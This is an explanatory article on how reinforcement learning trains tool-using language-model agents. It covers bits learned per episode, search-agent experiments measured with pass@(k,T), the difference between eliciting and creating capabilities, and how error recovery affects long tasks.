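*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), a tutorial on learning efficiently from limited data, distinguishes between what information an agent seeks, how it seeks it and what it retains. To illustrate the distinction, suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for entering the correct password, which was chosen at random from 1,024 possibilities. The password is also in a file that the agent can open.

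An agent that opens the file needs one episode to succeed, while an agent that makes one guess per episode and remembers nothing between episodes needs 1,024 on average. More than 99% of the guesser's groups of eight attempts contain no success, so they provide no learning signal for GRPO. The guesser's pass@1024 is still about 63%, although it has no information about the password.

Suppose the base model, with access to the file, opens it in 5% of episodes and then copies the password correctly 90% of the time, so it succeeds in about 4.5% of episodes. After training, it opens the file 98% of the time and copies the password correctly 99% of the time, so it succeeds in about 97%. The base model never contained the password, but training made success only about 22 times more likely. Comparing the trained model with a base model that lacks the file would be wrong here, because it would make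 a modest change in habits look like new knowledge.

If the password changes every episode, training can teach the agent only to read the file and copy what it finds. A password memorized from an earlier episode would be right one time in 1,024, so the agent has to read the file in each episode.

Suppose an agent has to enter a password stored in a file, and the password is the same in every episode. A policy can earn the full reward by copying the password from the file each time or by storing it in its weights and entering it without reading the file. Training reinforces the password tokens after a history that contains them, which may strengthen copying in general or may make the password more likely even when the file is missing. Both policies earn the same reward, but they can be told apart by changing the password in the file. An agent that copies will enter the new password, while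 one that relies on its weights will enter the old one.

The pressure to store the password in the weights may be weak. In a softmax model, the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to that token's own score is 1 minus its probability. If the agent already copies a token with 99% probability, this gradient is only 0.01, compared with almost 1 for a token it would hardly ever have written. Once every attempt in a group succeeds, all advantages are zero and learning stops. The pressure is stronger if opening the file uses up a scarce turn or sometimes fails. "How untried behavior and knowledge of the environment get into the weights" covers experiments on whether trained agents store such facts in practice.

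### Bits per episode

The password contains log<sub>2</sub> 1,024 = 10 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. Some researchers argue from such counts that reinforcement learning can teach a model very little per episode. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines estimate that GRPO-style methods learn roughly one bit per episode, since each episode ends in a single reward. Imitation training provides about one bit per token.

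"LoRA Without Regret" uses an estimate of at most one bit of information per attempt to explain why LoRA matched training of all the weights in reinforcement learning on mathematics, even when each correction had rank 1. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a much smaller correction to them. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, or at most 320,000 bits. The rank-1 correction for the model, Llama-3.1-8B, had about 3 million adjustable numbers, more than enough to store that much information.

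The argument behind the estimate is short. One episode's contribution to the update is G = A · S, where A is the advantage and S is the gradient of the trajectory's log-probability. Let R be the unknown reward function, and let I(X; R) be the number of bits that X reveals about R, given the policy and the training so far. Then

I(G; R) ≤ I(S, A; R) = I(S; R) + I(A; R | S)

Schulman and colleagues treat the mutual information I(S; R) as zero because the policy produces S without access to R. The only remaining source of information is the advantage, which can reveal at most one bit if it has two possible values.

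Toby Ord, in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), turns this into a comparison per token. Ord estimates that a model gains about 3 bits per token late in pretraining. In reinforcement learning on reasoning chains of more than 10,000 tokens, it gains less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For the longest agent tasks of late 2025, which Ord guessed might take a million output tokens, the figure falls below one bit per million. A full bit is also the best case. With a success rate of p, a binary reward reveals on average

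H(p) = −p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p)

bits, which equals 1 at a success rate of 50%, 0.29 at 5% and 0.08 at 1%. For one guess at the password, it is about 0.011.

A personal blog post, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, reports a test similar to the guessing case, in which a model had to memorize a random value from a range. In theory, a model that sees the value as a training target should need about one episode, while a model that learns only whether it was right should need more episodes as the range grows. The blogger reports that 60 training runs agreed with this prediction.

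The agent that reads the file sees the password, but masking keeps the file's contents out of the loss. The agent then writes the password itself, and those tokens do count. Neither of the blogger's cases covers this. S now contains the gradient of the probability of that password, so it depends on which password is correct. The term that Schulman and colleagues set to zero can now be as large as 10 bits. Their assumption holds when the model works alone but fails when the environment reveals something about what earns the reward. The same applies to other facts about an environment, such as the order of a function's arguments. An agent that reads the documentation and then calls the function correctly writes that order into its own action, where training can reinforce it.

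For agents, the limit of one bit per episode applies to what the reward adds, and the whole update can carry more. How much more depends on the reward, because the advantage A multiplies S. If the advantage is zero, the update is zero and nothing the agent read affects the weights. These figures are upper limits, and a model may learn far less. For example, an agent that already copies the password almost perfectly changes very little when training reinforces the copy. Tool outputs may total many thousands of tokens over a long episode, and most of their content will never appear in the agent's actions.

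Schulman and colleagues suggest that the one-bit figure may apply only to policy gradient methods, such as GRPO, because a method that trains the model to predict observations could extract more from each episode. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* describes a method of that kind. Ord notes that scoring partial success would supply more than one bit, and that knowing whether a task succeeded may be more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty discussion board comment.

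*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post, also discusses the value of the bits. It argues that most of what a model learns in pretraining has little to do with any particular task, while a reward concerns exactly the task at hand. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce large gains in a few hundred steps if the behavior it needs is only a few bits away from what the base model does, but it could not teach a model a language from scratch. The post predicts that developers will rely on imitation of agent-like examples to bring a model close enough before reinforcement learning starts.

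In the password example, "a few bits" is roughly 4.5, since making the successful trajectory 22 times more likely corresponds to log<sub>2</sub> 22 bits. The agent needs to learn the habit only once to use it with every new password. Learning a fixed password by guessing takes 10 bits, starting at about 0.011 bits per guess. Tools can therefore make a task much easier to learn by letting the model strengthen a habit it already has in weak form instead of acquiring a new fact.

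### Search engines and calculators

A search engine can return facts that a model could not have worked out by reasoning. When a model uses Python on a mathematics problem, the output follows from the code it wrote, so in principle the model could have found the result itself, though it might have made mistakes. The difference depends on what the program can access, and a Python program that opens an unfamiliar file supplies missing facts as a search engine does.

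Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with tools on both kinds of task and counted its tool calls on test problems. The figures in the table come from their method, RTPO.

| Benchmarks | Calls before training | Calls after training |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with Python, six benchmarks | 1,631 | 771 |
| Question answering with search, two benchmarks | 428 | 1,480 |

Accuracy rose on all eight benchmarks. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the untrained model made 17 Python calls and solved one problem, while the trained model made 4 calls and solved ten. Li and colleagues suggest that the untrained model repeatedly used Python to check its work because its reasoning was unreliable, and that training made the reasoning more reliable. On HotpotQA, where each question requires several facts, search calls rose from 204 to 613, and the score rose from 54.5 to 64.9 on a scale that gives partial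 credit for overlapping words.

The trained model made only four tool calls across the 30 AIME problems, so it must have solved at least six of the ten without any tool output. The trajectories for those problems contain no observations, so the gain resembles that of single-turn training, and it is hard to attribute new behavior there to the environment.

The setup may account for some of the drop in Python calls. After each tool call, the system removed the model's earlier reasoning from its history and kept only its visible comments, the call and the result. The model therefore lost its working so far if it made a call in the middle of a long solution, which was a reason to avoid calls it didn't need. Searches also removed earlier reasoning, but the trained model made more of them anyway, presumably because it had no other way to get the facts.

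The pattern also depends on the training method. With standard GRPO, Python calls fell further, from 1,631 to 220, but searches barely changed, from 428 to 440, and the HotpotQA score fell by about a point. RTPO's drop in Python calls was also uneven. It still made 482 calls on GSM8K, the easiest mathematics benchmark, compared with 59 for GRPO, but its accuracy was only one point higher. Jin and colleagues, who used a different algorithm but also rewarded only the final answer, saw their agent search more as training went on. An outcome reward can therefore teach an agent to look for missing facts, but it does not always do so, even when a single search would find them.

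## Whether trained agents solve tasks the base model cannot

Zhai and colleagues gave a base model and a trained agent the same search tool and counted the questions each could answer given many attempts. They also trained a third model by imitation on the same questions. The trained agent solved slightly more questions than the base model, but how to interpret this difference depends on how many attempts the base model gets.

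### Attempts and rounds of search

Pass@(k,T) is pass@k with a limit of T rounds of interaction on each attempt. If c<sub>T</sub> of n recorded attempts succeed under that limit, the estimate is

Pass@(k,T) = 1 − C(n − c<sub>T</sub>, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that all k picked attempts are failures. With no tool use allowed (T = 0), the measure is ordinary pass@k. When k equals n, a problem scores 1 if the model solved it at least once and 0 otherwise.

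Bridge questions show why the number of rounds needs its own limit. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent looks up the film, reads the director's name and then searches for that name. An agent with only one search has to guess the name. If it guesses correctly once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 0.6% chance of getting the name right at least once in 64 attempts. An agent with two searches can copy the name from the first result into the second search. The same holds for any tool output that is hard to predict, as *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) argues.

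Few of the bridge questions in the experiment were that strict. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 questions, the base model solved 3 with no search, 67 with one search, 76 with two and 77 with five. Each question had its own collection of only ten paragraphs, so a single search probably often found the paragraph with the answer.

### Two ways of training on the same 200 questions

The base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, with directions for the search tool in its prompt. The tool compared the words of a query with the ten paragraphs and returned the best match. Two of the ten contained the facts needed to answer the question. An attempt succeeded if its final answer matched the reference answer, ignoring small differences such as capitalization.

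The test had 100 problems in each of three categories. Comparison questions, such as which of two people was born first, need two searches that an agent can plan from the question alone. In bridge questions, the second search depends on the result of the first. The third category, mathematics without any tool, was a control because neither trained model had practised mathematics.

Both models were trained on the same 200 HotpotQA questions, half comparison and half bridge. One was trained with GRPO for ten passes over the questions, in groups of eight attempts with up to five rounds each, and received a reward of 1 only for a correct final answer. The other was trained by supervised fine-tuning on one demonstration per question. Zhai and colleagues built the demonstrations from the dataset's annotations of which paragraphs matter. In each one, the demonstrator searches for the title of one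 such paragraph, then the title of the other, and answers.

The table shows how many of 100 problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches where search was available. "Won" counts problems that only the trained model solved, and "lost" counts problems that only the base model solved.

| | Base model | GRPO agent | Supervised model | GRPO agent against base | Supervised model against base |
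|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 84 | 89 | 3 won, 3 lost | 5 won, 0 lost |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 86 | 85 | 5 won, 1 lost | 5 won, 2 lost |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 81 | 73 | 5 won, 1 lost | 3 won, 7 lost |

With up to five searches, whether the base model or the GRPO agent solved a higher percentage of bridge questions depended on the number of attempts.

| Attempts | Base model | GRPO agent | Supervised model |
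|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.3 | 33.5 | 27.4 |
| 4 | 53.5 | 54.1 | 48.9 |
| 16 | 67.5 | 69.0 | 64.1 |
| 64 | 77 | 81 | 73 |

The GRPO agent was slightly less reliable than the base model on a single attempt but did better with many attempts. Zhai and colleagues read this as a gain in capability with a small loss of reliability. The usual single-turn pattern is the reverse, and *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats that pattern as a loss of diversity.

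Training could produce the same crossing just by making the agent's attempts more varied, so that it does worse on a single attempt but reaches more answers over 64. The GRPO agent's attempts were somewhat more varied, averaging 45.5 different search sequences per bridge question against the base model's 40.1. Sampling the base model at a higher temperature, which makes less likely tokens more common, might therefore have closed the gap. The researchers sampled every model at a temperature of 0.7. They list a temperature sweep among the most important missing checks, although they were worried that training had reduced variety.

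On comparison questions, the GRPO agent's lead shrank with more attempts, which is the more familiar pattern. It led the base model by 27.8% to 18.6% on a single attempt and by four points at 64 attempts. Much of the early lead came from a weakness in the base model, which scored 18.6% when it could search five times but 31.6% when it could search at most twice, probably because it kept searching when it should have answered. With the two-search limit, the GRPO agent scored 29.9% on a single attempt, so it had no lead.

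Some successes at 64 attempts may also be guesses. With no searches allowed, the base model solved 6 comparison questions, the GRPO agent 24 and the supervised model 67. Many of these questions ask the model to choose between two named things, so a model that guesses will often be right at least once in 64 attempts. Both kinds of training seem to have made the model more likely to answer without evidence.

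### How much of the gain could be chance

The GRPO agent and the base model differed on only six bridge questions, and the agent did better on five of them. If neither model were better overall, each would be equally likely to do better on any of the six, and a split of 5 to 1 or more in either direction would occur with probability of about 0.22. The bridge result is therefore weak evidence that training enlarged the set of questions the agent could solve.

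The GRPO agent did better against the supervised model. It solved nine bridge questions that the supervised model missed and missed one that the supervised model solved. A split this uneven would occur by chance with a probability of about 0.02. However, three models and three categories allow nine such comparisons, and if they were independent, the chance of at least one reaching this level by luck would be about one in six. The supervised model solved three questions that the base model missed and missed seven that the base model solved, a split with a probability of about 0.34 by chance, so the experiment doesn't firmly show that supervised training reduced what the model could do, either.

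Zhai and colleagues call the gain small on comparison questions and substantial on bridge questions, but the GRPO agent won five and lost one in each category. If wins and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as the combined ten to two would have a probability of about 0.04. That is better evidence that training on search helped, but it gives no reason to think the gain is specific to questions whose searches depend on one another.

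Scores can move a lot for no obvious reason. On the mathematics problems, the supervised model won five and lost none, although it had trained only on search questions. That net gain is larger than the GRPO agent's on bridge questions.

Chance also affects the comparison, because "cannot solve" here means "did not solve in 64 attempts", and a model can fail 64 times at a problem it sometimes solves. At the usual 95% confidence level, 64 failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 4.6%. If two equally good models each have a 1% chance per attempt on the same dozen problems, each will on average solve three that the other misses. This is the same split as between the GRPO agent and the base model in mathematics.

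The researchers estimated this uncertainty by simulation. They took each model's observed success rate on each problem and redrew 64 attempts at that rate, 1,000 times. On bridge questions, the GRPO agent won an average of 5.0 problems (95% interval 2 to 8) and lost 2.7 (1 to 5). Its average net gain fell from four problems to 2.3, and the two intervals overlap. Zhai and colleagues' observation that the intervals stay above zero does not show that wins outnumber losses, because a count of problems won can never be negative.

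The GRPO agent solved 81 bridge questions, but its average in the simulated reruns was 77.2. For the total to fall that much, it must have solved about ten or more of the 81 in only a handful of the 64 attempts. The simulation can lower a model's total but never raise it, because it assumes that a question with no successes has no chance of success. It also leaves out the variation that would come from choosing different test questions or repeating the training.

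Two other checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training) had smaller gains. The GRPO agent solved 78 bridge questions after 850 training steps and 81 after 1,000. The researchers interpret this rise as a sign that late training was still extending the boundary of what the agent could solve, although average reward did not trend upward over those steps. They also trained a variant with a small bonus for retrieving a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. A memory conflict on the computing cluster stopped this run after 700 steps. The variant solved 78 bridge questions, including four that the base model missed, but it missed three that the base model solved.

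### Better searches or better use of the results

Zhai and colleagues used three tests to examine what GRPO had changed. The first measured how improbable the agent's text was under the base model, using 200 successful attempts at bridge questions. The base model's perplexity was 2.07 on the agent's search queries and 3.08 on its reasoning and answers. They infer that the agent had learned to reason differently about what it found, while its searches stayed close to the base model's.

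That inference needs a comparison with the base model's own attempts, which the test did not include. A line of reasoning can be worded in more ways than a short query, so it would probably have a higher perplexity even if training had changed nothing. The supervised model's successful attempts had the same pattern, with perplexities of 2.73 for queries and 3.93 for reasoning, although that model solved fewer bridge questions than the base model. The GRPO agent's perplexities were lower, so it stayed closer to the base model than the supervised model did.

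The diversity test counted the different sequences of search queries in 64 attempts at a question. The base model averaged 40.1 and the GRPO agent 45.5, but the supervised model averaged only 14.7. Imitating one demonstration per question had narrowed its searches. Of the GRPO agent's sequences, 83.9% did not appear in any of the base model's attempts at the same question. This is weak evidence of a large change in strategy, because two sequences count as different if a single word differs. The base model itself rarely repeats a sequence, so a second batch of its own attempts would also contain many new ones.

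In the last test, the researchers swapped search plans between the models. For each bridge question, they took the queries and results from one model's first successful attempt, removed its reasoning, and asked either model for a short answer.

| Searches from | Answer from | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 10 of 77 (13.0%) |
| Base model | GRPO agent | 11 of 77 (14.3%) |
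| GRPO agent | Base model | 12 of 81 (14.8%) |
| GRPO agent | GRPO agent | 12 of 81 (14.8%) |

The differences amount to one or two answers, well within the noise. All of these search plans had led to correct answers in their original attempts, but the new prompt left no room for step-by-step reasoning and reduced the success rate to about one in seven. The test was therefore a poor measure of how well either model uses search results. If anything, it suggests that the improvement came from better searches, while the perplexity test suggests that it came from better reasoning. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the agent improved mostly in how it used what it had retrieved.

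The most direct evidence for that conclusion comes from the five bridge questions that only the GRPO agent solved. The base model's first search usually found the name it needed for the second. The model then reworded the first question, wrote a query so specific that it missed the right paragraph, or picked out the wrong name. The GRPO agent's first search was nearly the same, but the agent copied the name into its next query. Training did not increase the number of useful searches, since neither model gained much from searching more than twice. These are only five cases, but they show a specific habit that training could have strengthened.

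### Expansion through reweighting

Zhai and colleagues conclude that GRPO expanded the agent's capability boundary by reweighting strategies the base model already had. Reweighting can expand this boundary because it is measured with only 64 attempts per question. For example, if training raises the success rate on a question from 0.5% to 5%, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts rises from about 27% to about 96%.

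The researchers' formal definition of the boundary allows unlimited attempts. Under that definition, no training could expand the boundary, because a softmax model gives every answer some probability. They write that the base model could not solve the newly solved questions in any number of attempts, but 64 attempts cannot establish that.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a term for the practical version of the boundary. A model's accessible support is the set of behaviors it can produce within finite limits on sampling, search and training. Training that makes behaviors within this set more reliable elicits a capability, and training that changes the set creates one. They also give a formula for the first case. If training maximizes reward minus a penalty β for moving away from the base model, the best possible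 policy is

q(y | x) = p<sub>0</sub>(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where p<sub>0</sub> is the base model, R is the reward for output y on task x, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, it follows that training multiplies the odds of success by a constant:

p′ / (1 − p′) = e<sup>1/β</sup> · p / (1 − p)

With β = 0.2, the constant is about 148. A success rate of 0.1% becomes about 13%, and the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts rises from 6% to nearly 100%. This is the ideal end point for one task, which real training only approaches, but in principle reweighting alone can turn a problem the model almost always fails into one it almost always solves given 64 attempts.

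Li and Liu treat a base model's ability to produce a behavior with more sampling as evidence that training only amplified a rare behavior. Zhai's team could check this with relatively few extra attempts. At a success rate of 1%, 300 attempts would include at least one success about 95% of the time. Running the base model 300 times on each of the five questions that only the trained model solved would take 1,500 attempts, less than a twentieth of the 32,000 used to evaluate each model on bridge questions. Both models would need the extra attempts, on the one question that only the base model solved as well as on these five, because the five are by definition questions the base model had failed.

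### Reinforcement learning against imitation

The supervised model is meant to rule out that the GRPO agent improved just by seeing the training questions. Both models trained on the same 200 questions, so Zhai and colleagues attribute the nine-to-one result to self-directed exploration. But the models shared only the questions. The supervised model trained on one demonstration per question, repeated three times, for about 12 minutes. The GRPO agent made 80 attempts at each question, 16,000 in all, over about 55 hours.

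The demonstrations also had a fixed form, and their search queries came from annotations that the model cannot see when it answers a new question. This might matter because, as *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) explains, a demonstration does not mark which of its tokens are useful, so imitation teaches the incidental wording along with the method. The supervised model's narrower searches are consistent with this explanation.

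Li and Liu argue that a comparison between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning is not well defined until the researchers say where the demonstrations came from. Training the supervised model on successful attempts by the base model would test exploration better, because both methods would then learn from the model's own behavior. Zhai's team did not run this comparison, so the nine-to-one result may show that these demonstrations were poor training data.

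When the demonstrations come from a stronger model, imitation often expands the set of problems a model can solve more than reinforcement learning does. In *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared a mathematics model, a version fine-tuned on the output of a stronger reasoning model, and that fine-tuned version after further training with reinforcement learning. They gave each 640 attempts at 60 competition problems. Supervised fine-tuning raised pass@k considerably, and reinforcement learning did not raise it further. Each model also solved some problems that another missed, so neither kind of training only added to the problems the model could solve.

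The evidence from agents is also mixed. In *Harness-Search* (2026), a search agent that learned only from 1,132 responses by a stronger model scored higher on every reported measure than an agent trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the two did not train on the same data. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning alone was unstable and brought limited gains for two small Qwen models using several tools in sequence. Supervised fine-tuning beforehand made training more stable and improved the results.

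Comparisons of this kind have rarely settled the question. A common summary of earlier work is that supervised fine-tuning memorizes and reinforcement learning generalizes. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that some of the studies behind this summary trained the supervised models only briefly or on data of uneven quality, and that many used small models or started from instruction-tuned ones. Zhai's experiment also started from a small, instruction-tuned model. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) finds researchers still divided over whether supervised training adds abilities or mainly changes how a model presents its answers.

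### Other tools and larger tests

Giving a model a tool does not guarantee that reinforcement learning will expand the set of problems it can solve. Deng and colleagues also tested models that could run Python code on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. Access to Python raised pass@k for both the base and trained models. As k grew, however, the base models caught up with or passed the trained models, with or without the tool. This agrees with the single-turn results of Yue and colleagues. It is also consistent with Zhai's explanation, because competition problems contain all the information the model needs, so it rarely has to look up a fact before it can take the next step.

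Zhai's experiment was small, with one 7-billion-parameter model, one search tool and 200 training questions. The researchers did not test larger models, other base models or publicly available search agents such as the one by Jin and colleagues. They also never allowed more than the five rounds used in training, and two searches were nearly always enough, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks that take dozens of steps.

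Zhu and colleagues came closest to replicating this result, applying Pass@(k,T) to a wider range of tasks that included programming, databases, tool use and a navigation game. They found that agents trained with reinforcement learning still outperformed their base models at up to 128 attempts.

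## How many ordinary steps make a trajectory the base model almost never produces

A trained agent can solve a task that its base model fails in all 128 attempts, even if the base model would often take each of the same steps. Small differences in the probability of each step multiply over a long trajectory.

### Small differences, multiplied

Suppose an agent must get all 40 steps of a task right. If each step goes right with probability 0.7, independently of the others, the agent succeeds about 6 times in ten million (0.7<sup>40</sup>). If each step goes right with probability 0.95, it succeeds about 13% of the time. Each step is only 1.36 times as likely to go right, but a fully correct trajectory is about 200,000 times as likely. In 64 attempts, the weaker agent has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of succeeding at least once, while the stronger agent is almost certain to.

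*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same arithmetic to work out how long a task an agent can manage. If each step goes right with probability p, the success rate falls to s after

H = ln s / ln p

steps. An agent with p = 0.95 has an even chance of finishing a task of 13 or 14 steps. At p = 0.99 the figure is 69 steps, and at p = 0.995 it is 138, so halving a small error rate doubles the length of task the agent can handle.

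This assumes that p stays constant and that the agent never corrects a mistake. The same work found that neither assumption holds for language models. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats independent compounding as a useful null model and finds that outcomes tend to split between runs that go well and runs that derail badly.

An early mistake that nobody corrects could produce such a split. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The mistake behind each failure occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence of the mistake appeared in the record before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Since the sample contains only failures, it does not show how often agents notice a mistake and go on to succeed.

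Success on a long task therefore depends on how often an agent makes mistakes and how often it recovers from them, and training could improve either.

### A lead that needs enough turns

Zhu and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on four interactive tasks. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid one move at a time. In DeepCoder-MT, it submits a program, sees which unit tests fail and revises it. BFCL tests calling software functions, and InterCode-SQL tests querying databases. The main runs used GRPO with 16 attempts per task and an outcome reward.

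The trained agents also stayed ahead of their base models at up to 128 attempts with two other training algorithms, with two other models and on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The researchers then fixed the number of attempts at eight and varied the number of turns allowed in each. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the 8-billion-parameter models solved at least once.

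| Task (full turn limit) | Base, a quarter of the turns | Trained, a quarter of the turns | Base, all turns | Trained, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (70) | 34.0 | 31.9 | 58.5 | 78.0 |
| DeepCoder-MT (10) | 42.8 | 31.5 | 56.8 | 66.5 |
| BFCL (24) | 4.8 | 3.8 | 37.8 | 45.0 |
| InterCode-SQL (10) | 29.8 | 27.0 | 40.8 | 49.4 |

On all four tasks, the trained agent did worse than its base model when given a quarter of the turns, but better when given half. The smaller model showed the same pattern, except that it tied with its base model on InterCode-SQL when given a quarter of the turns.

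A tight turn limit makes some tasks impossible, since an agent cannot cross a grid in fewer moves than the shortest path, but this does not explain the reversal. In DeepCoder-MT and InterCode-SQL, one correct submission is enough to solve a task, and on the other two tasks both models scored well below the best possible result for the turns they had.

### Ordinary actions and better recovery

To find out where the lead came from, Zhu and colleagues took intermediate states from the trajectories of both the base and trained 4-billion-parameter models. At each state, they drew 16 next actions from each model and compared the average quality. They measured quality as the share of unit tests passed for programs, and as the exact value of each move, assuming perfect play afterwards, for FrozenLake.

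The trained model's average score was higher than the base model's in only 46.8% of the programming states and 42.8% of the FrozenLake states. It tended to be worse early in a trajectory and better late. These scores may undervalue some actions, because a program that passes fewer tests can still reveal more about a bug, which helps an agent that has turns left.

The result reversed when the researchers introduced errors. In FrozenLake, they made a random move and kept the new state if it was farther from the goal. In DeepCoder-MT, they had a smaller model alter the program and kept the altered version if it passed fewer tests. From these states, the trained model's next action was better in 65.7% of cases on FrozenLake and 67.3% on DeepCoder-MT. When both models continued to the end, the trained model succeeded 51.3% of the time on FrozenLake, against 38.6% for the base model, and 38.5%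 of the time on DeepCoder-MT, against 22.9%.

The researchers call these constructed errors proxies. In DeepCoder-MT, most turns after the first probably follow a submission that failed some tests, so many of the ordinary states, where the trained model had no advantage, were error states too. Its advantage may therefore depend on the kind of error, and the constructed errors were ones that neither model had made.

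A test on BFCL used the models' own errors, taken from 191 trajectories that ended in a failed function call, about half from each model. Both models had one action to fix each error. The trained model corrected 41.4% and the base model 27.2%. In one example, the trained model removed an argument that the function did not accept, while the base model repeated the error.

A simple calculation shows how better recovery can produce a lead that appears only with enough turns. Suppose an agent that is on track goes off track with probability e at each step, and an agent that is off track gets back with probability r. The chance of being on track after n steps is

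r / (r + e) + e / (r + e) · (1 − r − e)<sup>n</sup>

With r = 0, this becomes (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>, the formula for an agent that never corrects itself. In an invented example, the base agent has e = 0.05 and r = 0.02, and the trained agent has e = 0.07 and r = 0.10, so the agent makes more mistakes after training but repairs them more often.

| Steps | Base agent on track | Trained agent on track |
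|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 87% |
| 5 | 78% | 75% |
| 10 | 63% | 65% |
| 40 | 32% | 59% |

The trained agent does slightly worse in short episodes and far better in long ones, as in the experiments. The calculation ignores the turns agents also need to finish the task, but it shows that an agent can take worse single actions and still get better long-run results.

### Recovery from an agent's own mistakes

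In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) had a strong language model mark every clear error in Qwen3-8B's trajectories on BFCL and a customer-service benchmark, and judge whether the agent later corrected it. Before training, the agent corrected 18.7% of its errors. Standard reinforcement learning with Reinforce++, a method related to GRPO, made errors rarer but left the correction rate largely unchanged.

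The two experiments measured different things. Li and Cai counted errors that each agent made on its own, so the trained and untrained agents faced different errors. If training removes the errors that are easiest to fix, the remaining ones are harder, and a steady recovery rate could hide some improvement. Zhu's team avoided this problem by giving both models the same states. Also, many of the errors Li and Cai counted may have produced no error message, while a failed function call or test gives the agent a visible signal. An agent could learn to respond to such signals without getting better at noticing its own mistakes when there is no signal.

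Li and Cai's standard training was also weak, raising the overall score only from 39.6 to 41.3, so it may have been too little to change recovery. Their method, ReflectPO, trains for recovery directly. After the agent makes a mistake, a stronger model writes a hint, and the agent continues from that point with the hint. The update then removes the hint so that the agent learns to recover without it. This raised the overall score to 45.4, but the recovery rate was only about 2.5 percentage points higher than with standard training.

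Ordinary successful trajectories may contain little practice at recovering from errors. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a computer-use agent on trajectories that showed recovery from errors, and another on the same amount of successful work from the same workflows. On new tasks started from scratch, pass@3 rose from 9.2% before training to 24.5% with the recovery examples and 13.8% with the successful ones. Both copies learned by imitation, whereas an agent that learns from outcome rewards practises recovery only when it makes mistakes, repairs them and still succeeds.

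### What the likelihoods of whole trajectories show

Zhu and colleagues also measured the base model's surprisal on Terminal-Bench trajectories. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the base model gives a text, and each extra nat means the text is about 2.7 times less probable. The average was 12.20 nats for the trained agent's actions and 10.25 nats for the base model's own actions, and the two distributions overlapped heavily. Zhu and colleagues conclude that each of the trained agent's actions remains plausible for the base model.

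The gap is only about 2 nats per action, a factor of 7, but over 40 actions it adds up to 78 nats, a factor of more than 10<sup>33</sup>.

The log-likelihood ratio between the trained and base models, summed over everything the agent wrote in a trajectory, including its reasoning, reached about 228 for the trained agent's successful trajectories and 26 for the base model's. A log ratio of 228 means that the trained model was about 10<sup>99</sup> times as likely as the base model to write that exact text in response to the same observations.

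The log-likelihood ratio between the trained and base models doesn't measure how much more often the trained model succeeds. Suppose the base model spreads its reasoning evenly over 100 equally good wordings at each turn, and training makes it always use one of them. After 40 turns the log-likelihood ratio is 40 × ln 100, or about 184, but the two models succeed equally often. The ratio grows with the length of the trajectory because each turn adds another difference in wording.

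To control for length, the researchers paired trajectories from the two models on the same task whose output lengths differed by at most 10%. The average difference between the trained and base models' ratios was still 186 nats across 193 pairs on Terminal-Bench and 806 nats across 283 pairs on BFCL. Length therefore does not explain the gap, but differences in wording still could. The likelihood gap was larger on BFCL, although training raised success least on that task at the full turn limit.

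The ratio is positive even for the base model's own trajectories. It should be zero or negative, because text sampled from a model is, on average, at least as probable under that model as under any other. It may be positive because the average includes only successful attempts, or because the researchers sampled at a low temperature, which favors likely tokens, as training also tends to do.

The likelihoods fit the idea that training strings together steps that are each ordinary for the base model. Even with 128 attempts, the base model solved fewer tasks than the trained model, which is stronger evidence that it rarely completes the whole sequence.

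### Training with changing turn limits

In the DeepCoder-MT run, the average reward for whole trajectories rose by 0.331 during training while the average quality of single actions fell by 0.097. Zhu and colleagues measured single actions on a fixed set of 512 states from the base model's trajectories, which may not be typical of the states the trained agent encounters. But the trained agent's poor results with few turns also suggest that its single actions got worse.

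One possible explanation is that an agent earns a reward of 1 whether it submits a correct program on its first attempt or its ninth. As long as the agent finishes within the limit, training does not directly favor a careful first attempt over a careless one followed by repairs.

Scoring every move can correct this where good scores exist. On FrozenLake, rewarding each move by its exact value made the trained agent's lead much less dependent on the turn limit. GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that compares actions taken from the same environment state, had the same effect. On BFCL, where no exact score is available, GiGPO and PPO did little better than GRPO when turns were scarce. A strong language model judging each step did not score reliably across tasks either.

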